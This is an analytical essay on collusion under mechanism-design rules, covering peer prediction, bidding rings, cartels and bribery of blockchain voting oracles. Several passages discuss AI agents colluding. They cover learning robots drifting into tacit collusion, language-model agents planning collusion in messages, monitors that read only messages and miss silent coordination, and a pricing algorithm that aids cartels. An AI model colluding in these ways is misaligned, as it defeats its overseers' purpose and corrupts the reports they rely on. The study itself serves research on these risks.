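Collusion here means coordination by some agents that benefits them and defeats the purpose of the rules they act under. This sets three conditions:

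- The agents coordinate, in the sense that each one's departure from the intended behaviour pays because the others depart too.
- Each of them ends up better off than if all had behaved as intended, counting any side payments.
- The designer gets a worse result, such as reports that no longer show whether the bridge is open.

| | Coordination | Gain to the agents | Defeats the rules' purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
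| Collusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation the designer wants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual deception | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared error | No | Sometimes | Yes |

By this definition, the agents Luo and colleagues studied were more like two individual cheats than a coalition, because neither needed the other to join in.

Collusion differs from welcome cooperation only in that it defeats the designer's purpose. The LessWrong essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* gives the example of friends who secretly plan a surprise party. Few people would call this collusion unless the guest of honour hated the party. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) likewise distinguishes collusion from miscoordination and conflict by the agents' incentives.

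### Same reports, different causes

Suppose both robots at the bridge run copies of one image-recognition model, which mistakes standing water for dry road. On wet days both report "clear" and collect their pay because their reports match. They mislead the designer, and they may earn more than robots with independent sensors. But neither robot's report depends on the other's. If a robot with a more accurate model replaced one of them, the other would still report "clear". This is a shared error, and the designer can fix it by using different models.

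The replacement test works only if the remaining robot keeps learning, because otherwise it keeps its habits regardless of its partner. If the robot gradually stops making the false report once nobody matches it, the reward for matching was sustaining the report.

An error can also turn into collusion. Suppose the robots keep training with a reward for matching reports, and one of them starts to recognise water. Its correct reports no longer match its partner's, so it loses reward and gradually returns to the mistake. The error began by accident, but it has become tacit collusion because the reward for agreement now sustains it.

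Two agents with the same random seed are a similar case. A seed is the number a program starts from when it generates "random" choices, so two programs with the same seed make the same choices. Suppose the robots guess when their sensors fail, and their guesses always match. At first this is only a correlation. But under the simple matching rule, two robots that both guess earn 1 a day, while two that report their sensor readings earn 0.8. If they learn to guess even when their sensors work, each robot's guess pays only because the other makes the same one, and all three conditions hold. The Correlated Agreement mechanism would not prevent this, because matching guesses that vary from day to day earn as much as reports based on the calendar, and both earn more than truthful reports.

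Learners can also start colluding by accident as they explore. Two robots with different seeds might both happen to try always saying "clear" in the same week. Both earn more than usual, so both become more likely to try it again. Once truthful days become rare enough, each robot's habit sustains the other's, regardless of how the habits began.

### When intent matters

Only the effect matters when judging a payment rule, because a designer who wants to know about the bridge loses as much from a learned habit as from a conspiracy. Intent and agreement matter for blame, since an operator who tells its robots to lie deserves different treatment from one who bought two copies of a faulty model. They also matter for the remedy, because closing a message channel may break up an agreement but does nothing about a habit that both robots learned from their rewards.

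Published definitions of collusion differ. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires agents to coordinate secretly, though it also counts tacit coordination that arises without communication. Secrecy seems a poor test, because colluders can operate in the open. Jurca and Faltings, for example, imagine a public blog where reviewers can read which lie pays best. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues offer a general definition for learning agents that requires neither secrecy nor intent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) draws on this definition. Slides from a *Cooperative AI seminar* instead define a colluder by its goals, as an agent that gives weight to a hidden objective in a shared task. That would miss collusion between two robots whose only goal is the reward they were given.

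Intent can also exist without effect. *Colosseum* (2026) describes "collusion on paper", in which language-model agents use their messages to plan collusion but often don't carry it out. A monitor that reads only messages would count these plans as collusion and miss the robots' silent habit.

### Whether a group gains, and whether it holds together

In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents, including a group of one, can change strategies so that some members gain and none loses. Truth-telling does not meet this strict requirement under many forms of peer prediction.

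A weaker requirement ignores group deviations that the group's own members would abandon. If a group agrees to lie but each member would then gain by secretly telling the truth, the designer may have little to fear. Game theorists call a state coalition-proof if it withstands every group deviation that is itself stable, including against smaller groups breaking away. This requirement is enough only if colluders cannot hold each other to the deal.

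*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows how the two requirements differ. A hundred agents each see a "high" or "low" signal, and two thirds of signals are high. An agent that sees "high" expects any other agent to have seen "high" with probability 0.8. One that sees "low" expects another "low" with probability 0.6. The designer treats each agent's report as a forecast of every other report, scores it with the quadratic rule and pays the agent the average score. When everyone is honest, agents earn 0.627 on average. Now suppose a group agrees, before seeing any signals, to report "high" whatever its members see, while everyone else is honest.

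| Size of the group | Result for its members |
|---|---|
| 2 to 27 | They earn less than by being honest |
| 28 to 33 | They earn more on average, but a member that sees "low" would gain by reporting it |
| 34 to 44 | They earn more on average, and no member gains by going back to the truth |
| 45 or more | They also earn at least as much as honest agents on the occasions when they see "low" |

Han and colleagues proved where the first and last thresholds lie, and the threshold at 34 members follows from the same payments. In a group of 28, each member earns 0.629, so colluding barely benefits them. A member that sees "low" would expect 0.40 if it kept to the agreement and 0.45 if it broke it. A group of 28 therefore needs some way to bind its members to the agreement, while a group of 34 doesn't.

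The first threshold is a little over a quarter of the agents, however many there are. In this example, using the logarithmic scoring rule instead would raise the threshold by only one agent.

### Jurca and Faltings's classification

Jurca and Faltings classify coalitions by whether their members can take different roles and whether they can pay each other. In the simplest kind, all the members follow the same strategy, and a blog post is enough to organise them. Assigning different roles is harder, because an organiser has to know who the members are and instruct each one. Side payments require a way to move money between members, which may not exist if the rewards are points that a website controls. The classification leaves out coalitions that can make side payments but can't assign roles, since anyone able to arrange the payments could probably arrange the roles too.

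| | One strategy for all, no side payments | Different roles, no side payments | Different roles and side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent may collude | Honesty can be the only equilibrium | Honesty can't be the only equilibrium, but the designer can ensure that no lying equilibrium is better for everyone | No rule works |
| Some agents are always honest | Honesty could be the only equilibrium in every simulated case | Honesty can often be a dominant strategy for the colluders if they make up no more than half of the agents | The designer can make the coalition's total pay highest when its reports are truthful overall |

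These results apply to yes-or-no signals, agents who share the same prior beliefs, and deterministic strategies. A lie survives without side payments only if it is an equilibrium among the colluders. If side payments are possible, members who gain can pay the others to stay in the coalition, so the designer has to consider the coalition's total income.

### Why even simple coalitions take four reports to stop

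Alice and other customers report on her plumber. Suppose all of them can agree on one strategy, but they can't pay each other. Alice's pay depends on her own report and on how many of the others say "good".

Good work makes Alice expect more "good" reports from the others. For honesty to pay, "bad" must earn her more at some number of "good" reports from the others, and "good" must earn her more at some higher number. To stop everyone from always saying "bad", the designer must make "good" pay more when none of the others says "good", so the first number can't be zero. To stop everyone from always saying "good", the designer must make "bad" pay more when all the others say "good", so the second number can't be the maximum. Both numbers therefore lie strictly between none and all, which requires at least three other reports, or four with Alice's.

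With four customers, the solution is to pay Alice when all but one of the other three agree with her. The plumber example uses approximately these payments, and requires honesty to be worth at least 1 more than lying.

| Alice's report | None of the others says "good" | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | A tiny amount |
| "Good" | A tiny amount | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |

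The rule works because even a good plumber disappoints some customers. In this example, honest customers all give the same report about 63 per cent of the time. When their reports differ, they can earn the large payments, which customers who agree to give the same report never receive. If Alice is satisfied, there is a 23.6 per cent chance that exactly two of the others are too, and a 3.9 per cent chance that exactly one is. She then expects 1.48 from saying "good" and 0.48 from saying "bad". If she is dissatisfied, she expects 2.84 from "bad" and 0.73 from "good".

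If everyone always says "bad", nobody earns anything, and any customer could collect the tiny payment by switching to "good". Likewise, if everyone always says "good", nobody earns anything, and any customer could get paid by switching to "bad". Because the payment for "bad" is large, it is also not an equilibrium for all four customers to reverse their reports.

### What changes when colluders have roles

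This rule fails if the customers can assign roles before they see the plumber's work. Suppose three of them always say "bad" and the fourth always says "good". Each of the three earns 12.37 every time, while honest customers average 1.82. The fourth earns the tiny amount, but would earn nothing by switching to "bad". So this is an equilibrium, and the reports contain no information about the plumber.

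Jurca and Faltings proved that every incentive-compatible rule of this kind has such an equilibrium. Since honesty pays, there must be some number *m* of other "bad" reports at which "bad" earns more than "good". Suppose *m* + 1 customers always say "bad" and the rest always say "good". Each customer in the first group sees *m* other "bad" reports and has no reason to change. Each customer in the second group sees *m* + 1. If they have no reason to change either, the assignment is an equilibrium. If they do, "bad" must also earn more at *m* + 1, so one of them can move to the first group without giving anyone there a reason to leave. Repeating this step leads to an equilibrium, at the latest when everyone says "bad".

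The designer can still make these equilibria unattractive. In the four-customer rule, the designer does this by giving the tiny payment for unanimous reports instead of for lone dissent. The fourth customer then prefers to join the others in saying "bad", and they all earn next to nothing. Jurca and Faltings showed that only three equilibria remain: everyone is honest, everyone says "bad", or everyone says "good".

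But this protection is weak if the same customers meet repeatedly, because they can take turns being the fourth instead of making side payments. Each would then average 9.28 per report, and a customer whose turn it was would gain only a tiny payment by breaking the agreement.

### Honest reporters outside the coalition

Jurca and Faltings conclude that if one of the four customers is always honest, honesty is the only equilibrium left for the other three. In both lying equilibria, all four customers ignore their experience, which an honest customer would not do.

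The conclusion doesn't follow if the fourth customer is honest regardless of the payments. Suppose the other three always say "bad". Whenever the honest customer is satisfied, which happens three times out of four, each liar agrees with two of the other three customers and earns 12.37. Saying "good" would earn a liar nothing. The liars' agreement is therefore stable and earns each of them 9.28 on average. The honest customer would earn more by joining them, so this is not an equilibrium among all four, but that doesn't help the designer if the customer is honest on principle. Jurca and Faltings warn that an agreement can be stable for the colluders even when it isn't an equilibrium for everyone.

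When two of the four customers are honest, a different set of payments makes truth a dominant strategy for the two colluders. A customer who reports "bad" earns 1.575 if none of the other three reports "good" and 3.575 if one does. A customer who reports "good" earns 2.203 if two of the others also report "good" and 0.943 if all three do. Whatever one colluder reports, the other expects to earn 1 more by telling the truth than by lying.

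No rule can do this when more than half of the agents collude, because a coalition that large can always disguise what the honest reporters said. Suppose Alice and two partners collude, the fourth customer is honest, and exactly one of the three reports other than Alice's is "good". If both of her partners said "bad", the "good" report came from the honest customer, so the payments must favour "good". If one of her partners said "good", the honest customer said "bad", so the payments must favour "bad". But the designer sees the same reports in both cases and has to pay the same.

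Stronger guarantees usually cost more. In the plumber example with four reports, the cheapest payments that secure each guarantee are roughly as follows.

| Guarantee | Average pay per honest report |
|---|---|
| Honesty is an equilibrium | 1.15 |
| Honesty is dominant for two colluders if the other two customers are honest | 1.25 |
| No lying equilibrium in which all follow one strategy pays more than honesty | 1.30 |
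| Honesty is the only equilibrium in which all follow one strategy | 1.82 |

Jurca and Faltings also generated 5,000 random problems with up to 25 reports. In at least 96 per cent of them, some set of payments made honesty a dominant strategy for a coalition of half the agents. The extra cost was small until about a third of the agents colluded, then rose exponentially.

### Coalitions that pool their income

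If every agent colludes and they can pay each other, the designer has no way to encourage honesty. The payments depend only on the reports, so the coalition can find the set of reports that earns the most in total, submit it every time and divide the money. The designer could make the total the same for every set of reports, but the coalition would then have no reason to prefer the truthful one.

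A payment rule can make honesty a coalition's best strategy if one customer outside it reports honestly, even if the designer doesn't know who that is. Suppose three of the four customers pool their experiences and their income, or are really one person with three accounts. Jurca and Faltings showed how to set the payments so that the coalition's total equals a proper score for a forecast of the honest customer's report. In the plumber example, submitting no "good" reports counts as a forecast that the honest customer has a 15 per cent chance of being satisfied. One, two or three "good" reports count as forecasts of 34, 86 and 90 per cent. These are the chances that a coalition with that many good experiences should expect, so it earns the most by submitting the true number of "good" reports, no matter which members submit them.

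But a rule that withstands a large coalition may fail against a smaller one. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge this but believe the rule would deter smaller coalitions in practice. The plumber example suggests it would not. If the designer uses the quadratic scoring rule and all four customers act independently, a satisfied customer who expects the others to be honest would earn 0.19 by saying "good" and 1.02 by saying "bad". The payments give the coalition the right total but divide it very unevenly among the members. To prevent this, the designer would have to know the coalition's size or add separate conditions for each possible size.

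These payments can also be very expensive. In the simulations, their cost rose exponentially once a coalition with side payments controlled more than half of the reports. It was well above the cost of stopping colluders who couldn't pay each other.

### Competitors who judge each other

Agents who evaluate one another can also collude by trading favours. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) reviews rules for situations in which the people competing for a prize also decide who wins it. Many are impartial, meaning that a competitor's report can't affect that competitor's own chance of winning. This removes the incentive to disparage a rival, but two competitors can still agree to praise each other. In academic peer review, several researchers may form a ring in which each favours the next one's paper.

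Olckers and Walsh conclude that groups can manipulate most existing peer mechanisms. A partial exception divides the competitors into groups and lets each group judge only the others. Colluders can then help each other only if they are in different groups. If ten competitors are split at random into two groups of five, any given pair has a 56 per cent chance of being separated and so able to trade votes. Noga Alon and colleagues proved in 2011 that, when the number of winners is fixed, no rule can both withstand every group and reliably choose well-supported winners.

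Limiting the total payout can help prevent collusion. Suppose an aid agency gives money to anyone who claims to be poor and whose neighbour agrees. A rich person can then bribe a neighbour to agree. Under a scheme Ashok Rai proposed in 2002, two neighbours share a fixed budget. If only one is poor, that person gets all of it, and if both claim to be poor, each gets half. A poor person who vouches for a rich neighbour loses as much as the neighbour gains, so the pair has no extra money to divide. But poor people with poor neighbours receive less, and two rich neighbours would still gain by vouching for each other.

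Carvalho and Larson (2010), in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, show how a rule can invite bribery even when no agent gains by lying on its own. Suppose five agents share a reward of 100, and each divides ten points among the other four. Every point is worth 2 to the agent who receives it. The points an agent gives don't affect its own share, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Any bribe below 2 for an extra point therefore leaves both sides better off.

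Their second rule asks each agent to predict how the group would rate each colleague, and bases part of the agent's pay on how well its predictions fit the others' predictions. If accuracy carries enough weight, a false prediction costs the liar more than it earns the colleague, so no bribe can benefit both. But with *n* agents, that weight means the ratings an agent receives can determine less than 1/*n* of its maximum pay. For 100 agents, this is less than 1 per cent, so pay depends almost entirely on forecasting skill rather than on what each agent contributed.

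### When agents compare notes first

Most of the rules for eliciting reports in this section assume that agents don't know what the others have seen. Communication can remove that uncertainty even if every message is true. Suppose the designer pays robots A and B for matching reports, and B's sensor shows that the bridge is blocked. If B knows nothing else, it expects "blocked" to match A's honest report 80 per cent of the time. But if A has truthfully told B that its own sensor shows "clear" and that it will report this, B can guarantee a match by reporting "clear" too, and the designer doesn't learn what B observed.

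Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly better once agents have compared their signals. Suppose Alice has learned that exactly two of the other three customers will say "good". If the plumber did good work for her, "good" must pay more than "bad" against those three reports. If he did bad work, "bad" must pay more against the same three reports. No rule can do both, because the payments depend only on what the customers report. The rules work only because Alice's experience changes what she expects the others to say, and it can't do that if she already knows.

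Small groups can take advantage of this. In the example with 100 agents, a group that agreed on its reports beforehand needed 28 members to gain. But Han and colleagues point out that if members can share their signals, truth-telling fails against groups of a fixed size, no matter how many other agents there are.

The designer can try to collect the reports before the agents talk. Han and colleagues give the example of a website that allows workers only 30 seconds to answer after seeing a task. Delivery robots could send the designer their sensor readings before exchanging news about the roads. This works only if the robots have no other way to communicate. If they do, the designer could treat the robots that talk to each other as a single forecaster and score their combined reports against an honest outsider's report. The designer would need to know which robots talk to each other.

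## How colluders deal with private information among themselves

Agents who pool their private information can defeat many payment rules, but only if they tell each other the truth. A member of a coalition may gain by misleading its partners, just as it may gain by misleading the designer. Like the designer, the coalition must therefore give its members an incentive to report truthfully.

Economists first studied this in bidding rings, groups of bidders who agree not to compete at an auction. Graham and Marshall's *Collusive Bidder Behavior* (1987) criticizes an earlier analysis for simply assuming that ring members tell each other the truth. The ring first wins the item cheaply, then holds a private auction, called a knockout, to decide which member gets it.

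### Two bidders who would rather not compete

Suppose two robot firms, A and B, bid for the use of a charging station. Each firm knows only what the station is worth to itself, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The seller holds a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other firm's bid. The seller sets no reserve price (the lowest price it would accept). A firm that competes does best by bidding its true value.

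| | Seller's average revenue | Each firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The firms compete | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| They take turns at a price of zero | 0 | 1/4 |
| The firm with the higher value always wins at a price of zero | 0 | 1/3 |

The higher of the two firms' values for the station averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. When the firms compete, their combined profit averages the difference, 1/3. If they take turns instead, they pay nothing, but the station often goes to the firm that values it less, so their combined profit averages only 1/2. To earn the full 2/3, they have to find out whose value is higher.

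If the ring only asked, both firms would claim a value of 1. The winner must therefore pay the loser something, and the amount matters. If the winner paid half of the value it had claimed, each firm would claim only two thirds of its true value. A payment of one third of the claimed value makes both firms honest. Suppose B is honest and A, whose true value is *v*, claims *r*. A wins with probability *r*, and its expected gain is

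*r*(*v* − *r*/3) + (1 − *r*²)/6 = *rv* − *r*²/2 + 1/6.

The first term is A's gain from winning, and the second is the payment it can expect as the loser. The total is highest when *r* = *v*. Exaggerating makes A more likely to win, but A then pays more for the station and gives up the chance of being paid by B. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, derive the equivalent payments for a ring of suppliers.

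An honest firm expects to gain *v*²/2 + 1/6, compared with *v*²/2 if the firms compete. Joining the ring is worth an extra 1/6 to every firm, even one that has no use for the station. The agreement also holds without enforcement at the auction, provided the knockout winner still bids its true value, because the loser could win only by paying more than the station is worth to it. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the knockout winner would bid almost nothing and the other firm could cheaply outbid it. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, found the same contrast for rings that include only some of the bidders and cannot control what their members bid.

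*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) calls a ring with side payments a strong cartel and one without them a weak cartel. It shows that a weak cartel can do no better than have all its members submit the same bid. In this example, if both firms bid zero and the winner were chosen at random, each firm would get 1/4, the same as from taking turns.

A weak cartel can still find out which firm has the higher value, but doing so costs the firms more than they gain. Suppose the firms in a first-price auction agree to bid 1/3 if their value is above 1/2 and zero otherwise. A firm with a value of exactly 1/2 is indifferent between the two bids, so neither firm has a reason to bid dishonestly. The average value of the station to the winner rises from 0.5 to 0.625, but the seller now collects 0.25 on average, which leaves the firms 0.375 to share instead of 0.5. Claiming a high value has to cost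 money, or every firm would do it, and without side payments that money goes to the seller.

### A contract inside the designer's contract

The seller in this example did not adapt its rules to the ring. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, and Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, studied what a designer can achieve if it expects the agents to collude. They treat the agents' agreement, or side contract, as a second mechanism inside the designer's. In Laffont and Martimort's 1998 version of the later paper, the game has four steps:

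1. Two agents learn their own values. The designer announces its rules, and the agents decide whether to take part.
2. A third party proposes a side contract. This lays down what the agents will report to the designer for each pair of true values, and what they will pay each other.
3. Each agent accepts or refuses. If either refuses, both play by the designer's rules on their own.
4. If both accept, they tell the third party their values. It then tells them what to report and enforces the side payments.

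The third party stands for whatever makes the agents keep their word, such as the prospect of future dealings. It tries to maximize the agents' total gain, but it doesn't know their values and they can't prove them. Its contract must therefore make honesty each agent's best choice, leave no agent worse off than if it had refused, and use side payments that sum to zero.

Laffont and Martimort call a rule weakly collusion-proof if the third party cannot do better by changing the agents' reports. Using the same reasoning as the revelation principle, they proved that a designer loses nothing by considering only such rules, since the designer can build the side contract's false reports into the rule itself. The guarantee is "weak" partly because it assumes that refusing the side contract reveals nothing about an agent's value.

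### Why correlated signals become less useful

Suppose a clear bridge is worth either 80 or 40 to each of two owners. Both values are equally likely, and the owners' values match 80 per cent of the time. The designer wants to charge each owner exactly what the bridge is worth to them, but an owner who values it at 80 would rather claim 40.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 how a designer can prevent this by making one agent's bill depend on the other's report. This is the same idea as peer prediction. For example, an owner who claims 80 pays 80, while one who claims 40 pays 25 if the other also claims 40, and 100 if the other claims 80.

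If the other owner is honest, an owner who values the bridge at 40 pays 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40 on average. An owner who values it at 80 would pay an average of 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 100 = 85 by claiming 40, which is more than the bridge is worth to it, so it tells the truth. The designer therefore collects the bridge's full value to the owners.

But if both owners always claim 40, they pay only 25 each. They need neither side payments nor knowledge of each other's values to do this, and an owner who broke the agreement would pay 80. Weaker correlation between the owners' values makes the problem worse because the designer has to use larger rewards and penalties. If the values matched only 55 per cent of the time, the designer would have to pay each owner at least 140 when both claimed 40.

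Laffont and Martimort worked out the best weakly collusion-proof rule for two agents with two possible values, when the designer also chooses how much of a public good to provide.

| Correlation between the agents' values | Best result without collusion | Best result with collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents with high values keep some of their gain, and the designer often provides too little | The same |
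| Weak | The designer provides the ideal amount and agents keep no gain | Agents with high values keep some of their gain, and the designer often provides too little |
| Almost perfect | The designer provides the ideal amount and agents keep no gain | Close to the result without collusion |

When correlation is weak, the colluders' ignorance of each other's values does not help the designer. The limits on the designer's rule are the same as if the colluders could prove their values to each other.

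When the agents' values are almost perfectly correlated, their ignorance of each other's values makes it harder to collude. The designer can refuse to provide the good if the reports differ, and heavily fine the agent that claimed the high value. Mixed pairs, with one high value and one low, are rare, so the designer loses little by doing this. If the two agents in a mixed pair could prove their values, they would agree to both claim a low value and escape the fine. But a third party that relies on their word can't safely offer this. An agent with a high value probably has a partner with a high value too. If it told the third party that its value was low, the pair would look mixed, and the third party would have both agents claim low values. To spare the rare mixed pairs the fine, the third party would have to give up too much in the common case where both values are high.

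The 1997 paper assumed independent values and rules that treat all agents alike. Laffont and Martimort later concluded that when values are independent, a designer who may treat agents differently can always prevent collusion without any loss to itself. The best rule for weakly correlated values also has equilibria in which one agent always claims a low value, but these do not raise the agents' combined average gain.

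### Selling the problem to the coalition

Che and Kim reached a more optimistic conclusion by having the designer take a fixed gain and leave the rest to the agents. Suppose a buyer wants to hire one of two suppliers for a job. Each supplier's cost is private and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In an ordinary second-price auction, the lower bidder gets the job and the buyer pays the higher bid, which averages 2/3. Suppliers who collude can raise the price to 1.

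Under Che and Kim's rule, the buyer pays 2/3 to the supplier with the higher bid, who must pay the lower bidder its bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost *θ* bids 1/2 + *θ*/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.9, the bids are 0.6 and 0.8. The first supplier receives 0.6 for doing the job and gains 0.3, and the second keeps the remaining 0.067. The suppliers receive 2/3 between them whatever they bid, and the one with the lower cost already does the job, so collusion can't increase their total gain.

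The case is harder when a rule deliberately wastes something. When bidders compete, the seller of the charging station earns the most by setting a reserve price of 1/2, even though the station then sometimes goes unused. Suppose the seller changes the payments so that it always receives 5/12, its average revenue with this reserve price. The bidders would now like to use the station every time, but they can't afford to.

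| Average amounts | Used only if a value is above 1/2 | Always used |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the station to its user | 7/12 | 8/12 |
| Payment to the seller | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Left for the two bidders | 2/12 | 3/12 |
| Least that keeps both honest and willing to take part | 2/12 | 4/12 |

The ring needs honest claims from its members to decide who should use the station, and it has to pay them as much for honesty as the seller would. The seller chose the reserve price that left it the most money after those payments, so any other plan leaves the ring short of money once it has paid the seller.

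Che and Kim proved that, when signals are independent and agents care only about their average gain, this method secures any average payoff the designer could get without collusion. It needs only two agents, and the designer doesn't have to know how the coalition shares its gains.

Correlated signals require at least three agents and a further condition. For each agent *i*, take every combination of a true signal and a report, and list the probabilities of all possible sets of reports when the others are honest. These lists form the rows of a matrix Π*ᵢ*. For some pair of agents *i* and *j*, the rank of the two matrices stacked together must be

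rank(Π*ᵢ*) + rank(Π*ⱼ*) − 1.

Roughly, a lie by one agent must produce a pattern of reports that the other could not produce. If each agent has finitely many possible signals, this condition holds for almost every pattern of correlation with four or more agents. With three agents, at least one must also have more than two possible signals.

The number of agents explains the difference from Laffont and Martimort's result. With two agents and two signals each, the designer can set 8 payments but must satisfy 12 equations. Adding a third agent with three signals gives the designer 36 payments and 29 equations. But the problem returns if only two of the three agents collude. Che and Kim's method can stop smaller coalitions when signals are independent, provided that stricter conditions hold and the designer knows two of the coalition's members. They acknowledge that the method does not extend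 to smaller coalitions when signals are correlated.

The suppliers must also commit before they know each other's costs. If the costs turn out to be 0.90 and 0.96, the bids are 0.80 and 0.82, and both suppliers lose money. In Che and Kim's model, agents can neither collude over whether to take part nor walk away once they see the result.

Che and Kim's model doesn't fit peer prediction. Their buyer gains the same from the finished job whatever the suppliers' costs are, so a fixed price protects the buyer completely. But the designer at the bridge wants to know what the robots saw, and a fixed payment would give them no reason to report it. Che and Kim's result is therefore compatible with Jurca and Faltings's proof that no payment rule works if all the reporters collude and can pay each other.

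### Paying for honesty with future business

Firms that meet repeatedly can replace side payments with promises about future sales. Athey and Bagwell (2001), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, studied firms that see each other's prices but not each other's costs, which change independently each period. A cartel earns the most when the lowest-cost firm makes the sales, so a high-cost firm has to admit that its cost is high and give up business.

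Suppose two firms each have a cost of 0 or 4, with equal probability, and sell at an agreed price of 10. They have one sale to share in each period, and each firm tells the other its cost. If their claims differ, the firm that claims the lower cost gets the whole sale. Otherwise they split it. A firm with a cost of 4 that claimed 0 would gain an extra half of a sale on average, which is worth 3 in profit.

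Now the cartel promises that a firm that gives way will get the whole sale the next time the two costs match. If the firms are patient, this promise is worth about 4 to the firm that gets the sale and costs the other about 4. Claiming a high cost is then worth about 4 more in future business than claiming a low one. This keeps a high-cost firm honest, since lying would gain it only 3 today. A low-cost firm stays honest too, because claiming a high cost would lose it 5 today. The cartel loses nothing by keeping the promise, because its total profit is the same whichever firm makes the sale when their costs are equal.

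Offering a firm a sale tomorrow if it gives up one today can reveal its cost only if costs change. If each firm's cost is permanent, a firm earns the same margin on both sales, whether its cost is high or low, so the offer attracts either both kinds of firm or neither. *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey, 2004) reports that when costs are permanent, and under a standard assumption about how they are distributed, sufficiently patient firms do best to charge one price and share the market equally. Like a weak cartel that submits identical bids, they don't try to find out who is more efficient.

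### Comparing sales reports

Members of many cartels can't see each other's prices. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) describe the cartels in lysine, an animal feed additive, and citric acid, where sellers negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers. The lysine producers had assigned each member a tonnage, including 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto and 48,000 for Archer Daniels Midland in 1992. But neither prices nor sales were public, so a member could secretly undercut the others.

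*On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) shows how unverifiable sales reports can help colluding firms detect undercutting. The explanation relies on rivals' sales being more closely correlated when the firms charge similar prices than when one undercuts the other.

Suppose that when neither of two sellers cuts its price, each has high sales in half of all months, and their sales are both high or both low in 90 per cent of months. Each month they tell each other whether their sales were high or low, and a mismatch starts a price war. If B is honest, an honest report from A matches 90 per cent of the time and a false one only 10 per cent, so A has a reason to tell the truth. Suppose A then secretly cuts its price, and its sales are high every month while B's still vary with demand. A's sales no longer help it guess what B will report, so any report matches only half the time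 and A can't hide the price cut by lying. The scheme would be weaker if the price cut left B with low sales nearly every month, since A could then report low sales too.

These sales reports are cheap talk, but comparing them gives the firms a reason to be honest, as in peer prediction. The cartel has an advantage over an outside designer because its members suffer if the reports become useless. If both firms always reported high sales, their reports would match every month, but neither could catch the other cutting prices, which would put the cartel's high prices at risk.

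Price wars are an expensive punishment, and in this example even honest firms would start one in about 10 per cent of months. Spector (2020) argues in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* that firms can instead use the reports to reallocate market shares. Early reports may help them even if accurate sales figures become public later.

An intermediary can also supply information that the firms lack. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models a pricing algorithm that serves several competing firms, observes demand and chooses what to tell them. To maximize their joint profit, the algorithm tells the firms the exact level of demand when it is below a threshold, and otherwise tells them only that it is above the threshold. A firm gains most from undercutting its rivals when demand is highest, and this policy keeps the firms from knowing when that is.

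## Bribes and false identities where nobody is in charge

Most of the payment rules described so far assume that the designer knows who the agents are and that nobody else is paying them. In an open system, anyone can join under as many names as they like, and outsiders can bribe the participants.

Blockchains, the best-known open systems, are shared records that many computers maintain without a central operator. People use them to run smart contracts, programs that pay out money automatically when some condition is met. Such a program can't check whether a bridge is open or whether two countries have signed an agreement, so it depends on an oracle, a system that supplies facts from outside the blockchain. Some oracles establish the facts by holding a vote.

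### Paying voters to side with the majority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a voting scheme called SchellingCoin. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who described how people can coordinate without communicating if each chooses what they expect the others to choose. Voters answer a factual question, and everyone in the majority earns a reward. If each voter expects the others to tell the truth, each does best by telling the truth too. But everyone giving the same false answer is also an equilibrium, as it was for the two robots that earned money for matching reports.

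Suppose a smart contract will pay a delivery firm 5,000 in compensation if the bridge was blocked on Monday. The bridge was clear. Each of 101 voters earns 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The firm promises to pay 11 to each person who votes "blocked", but only if "clear" wins.

| | You vote "clear" (true) | You vote "blocked" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the others vote "clear" | 10 | 11, from the firm |
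| Most of the others vote "blocked" | 0 | 10 |

Voting "blocked" pays more in both rows, except when the other 100 voters are tied and either vote earns 10. If all the voters follow their incentives, "blocked" wins, the voters collect their ordinary rewards and the firm pays nothing.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) credits this idea to Andrew Miller. *P* is the ordinary reward, and epsilon is the small amount the briber adds to it. The voters have to believe the promise, so the firm can lock the money in its own smart contract. At most 50 people can vote "blocked" and still lose, so the firm only has to lock up 550, and it gets all of that back if the attack works.

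Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) distinguish bribes paid for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. In the P + epsilon attack, the briber pays only if the attack fails. The briber therefore bears the risk of failure, and even voters who are certain that the truth will win earn more by voting against it.

It is less clear how well the attack would work in practice. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) describes the attack as theoretical. Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has the same weakness, since miners earn a reward only if they work on the version of the record that wins. Bitcoin has survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners are honest on principle to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

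### Deposits, appeals, secrecy and counter-bribes

Suppose each voter must deposit 200 and loses it by voting with the minority. Someone who votes "blocked" and loses now gives up 210, so the firm must promise 211 instead of 11. It needs 10,550 to make the promise credible, but it still pays nothing if the attack works. Deposits therefore keep out bribers who can't raise the money, but they don't make a successful attack more expensive.

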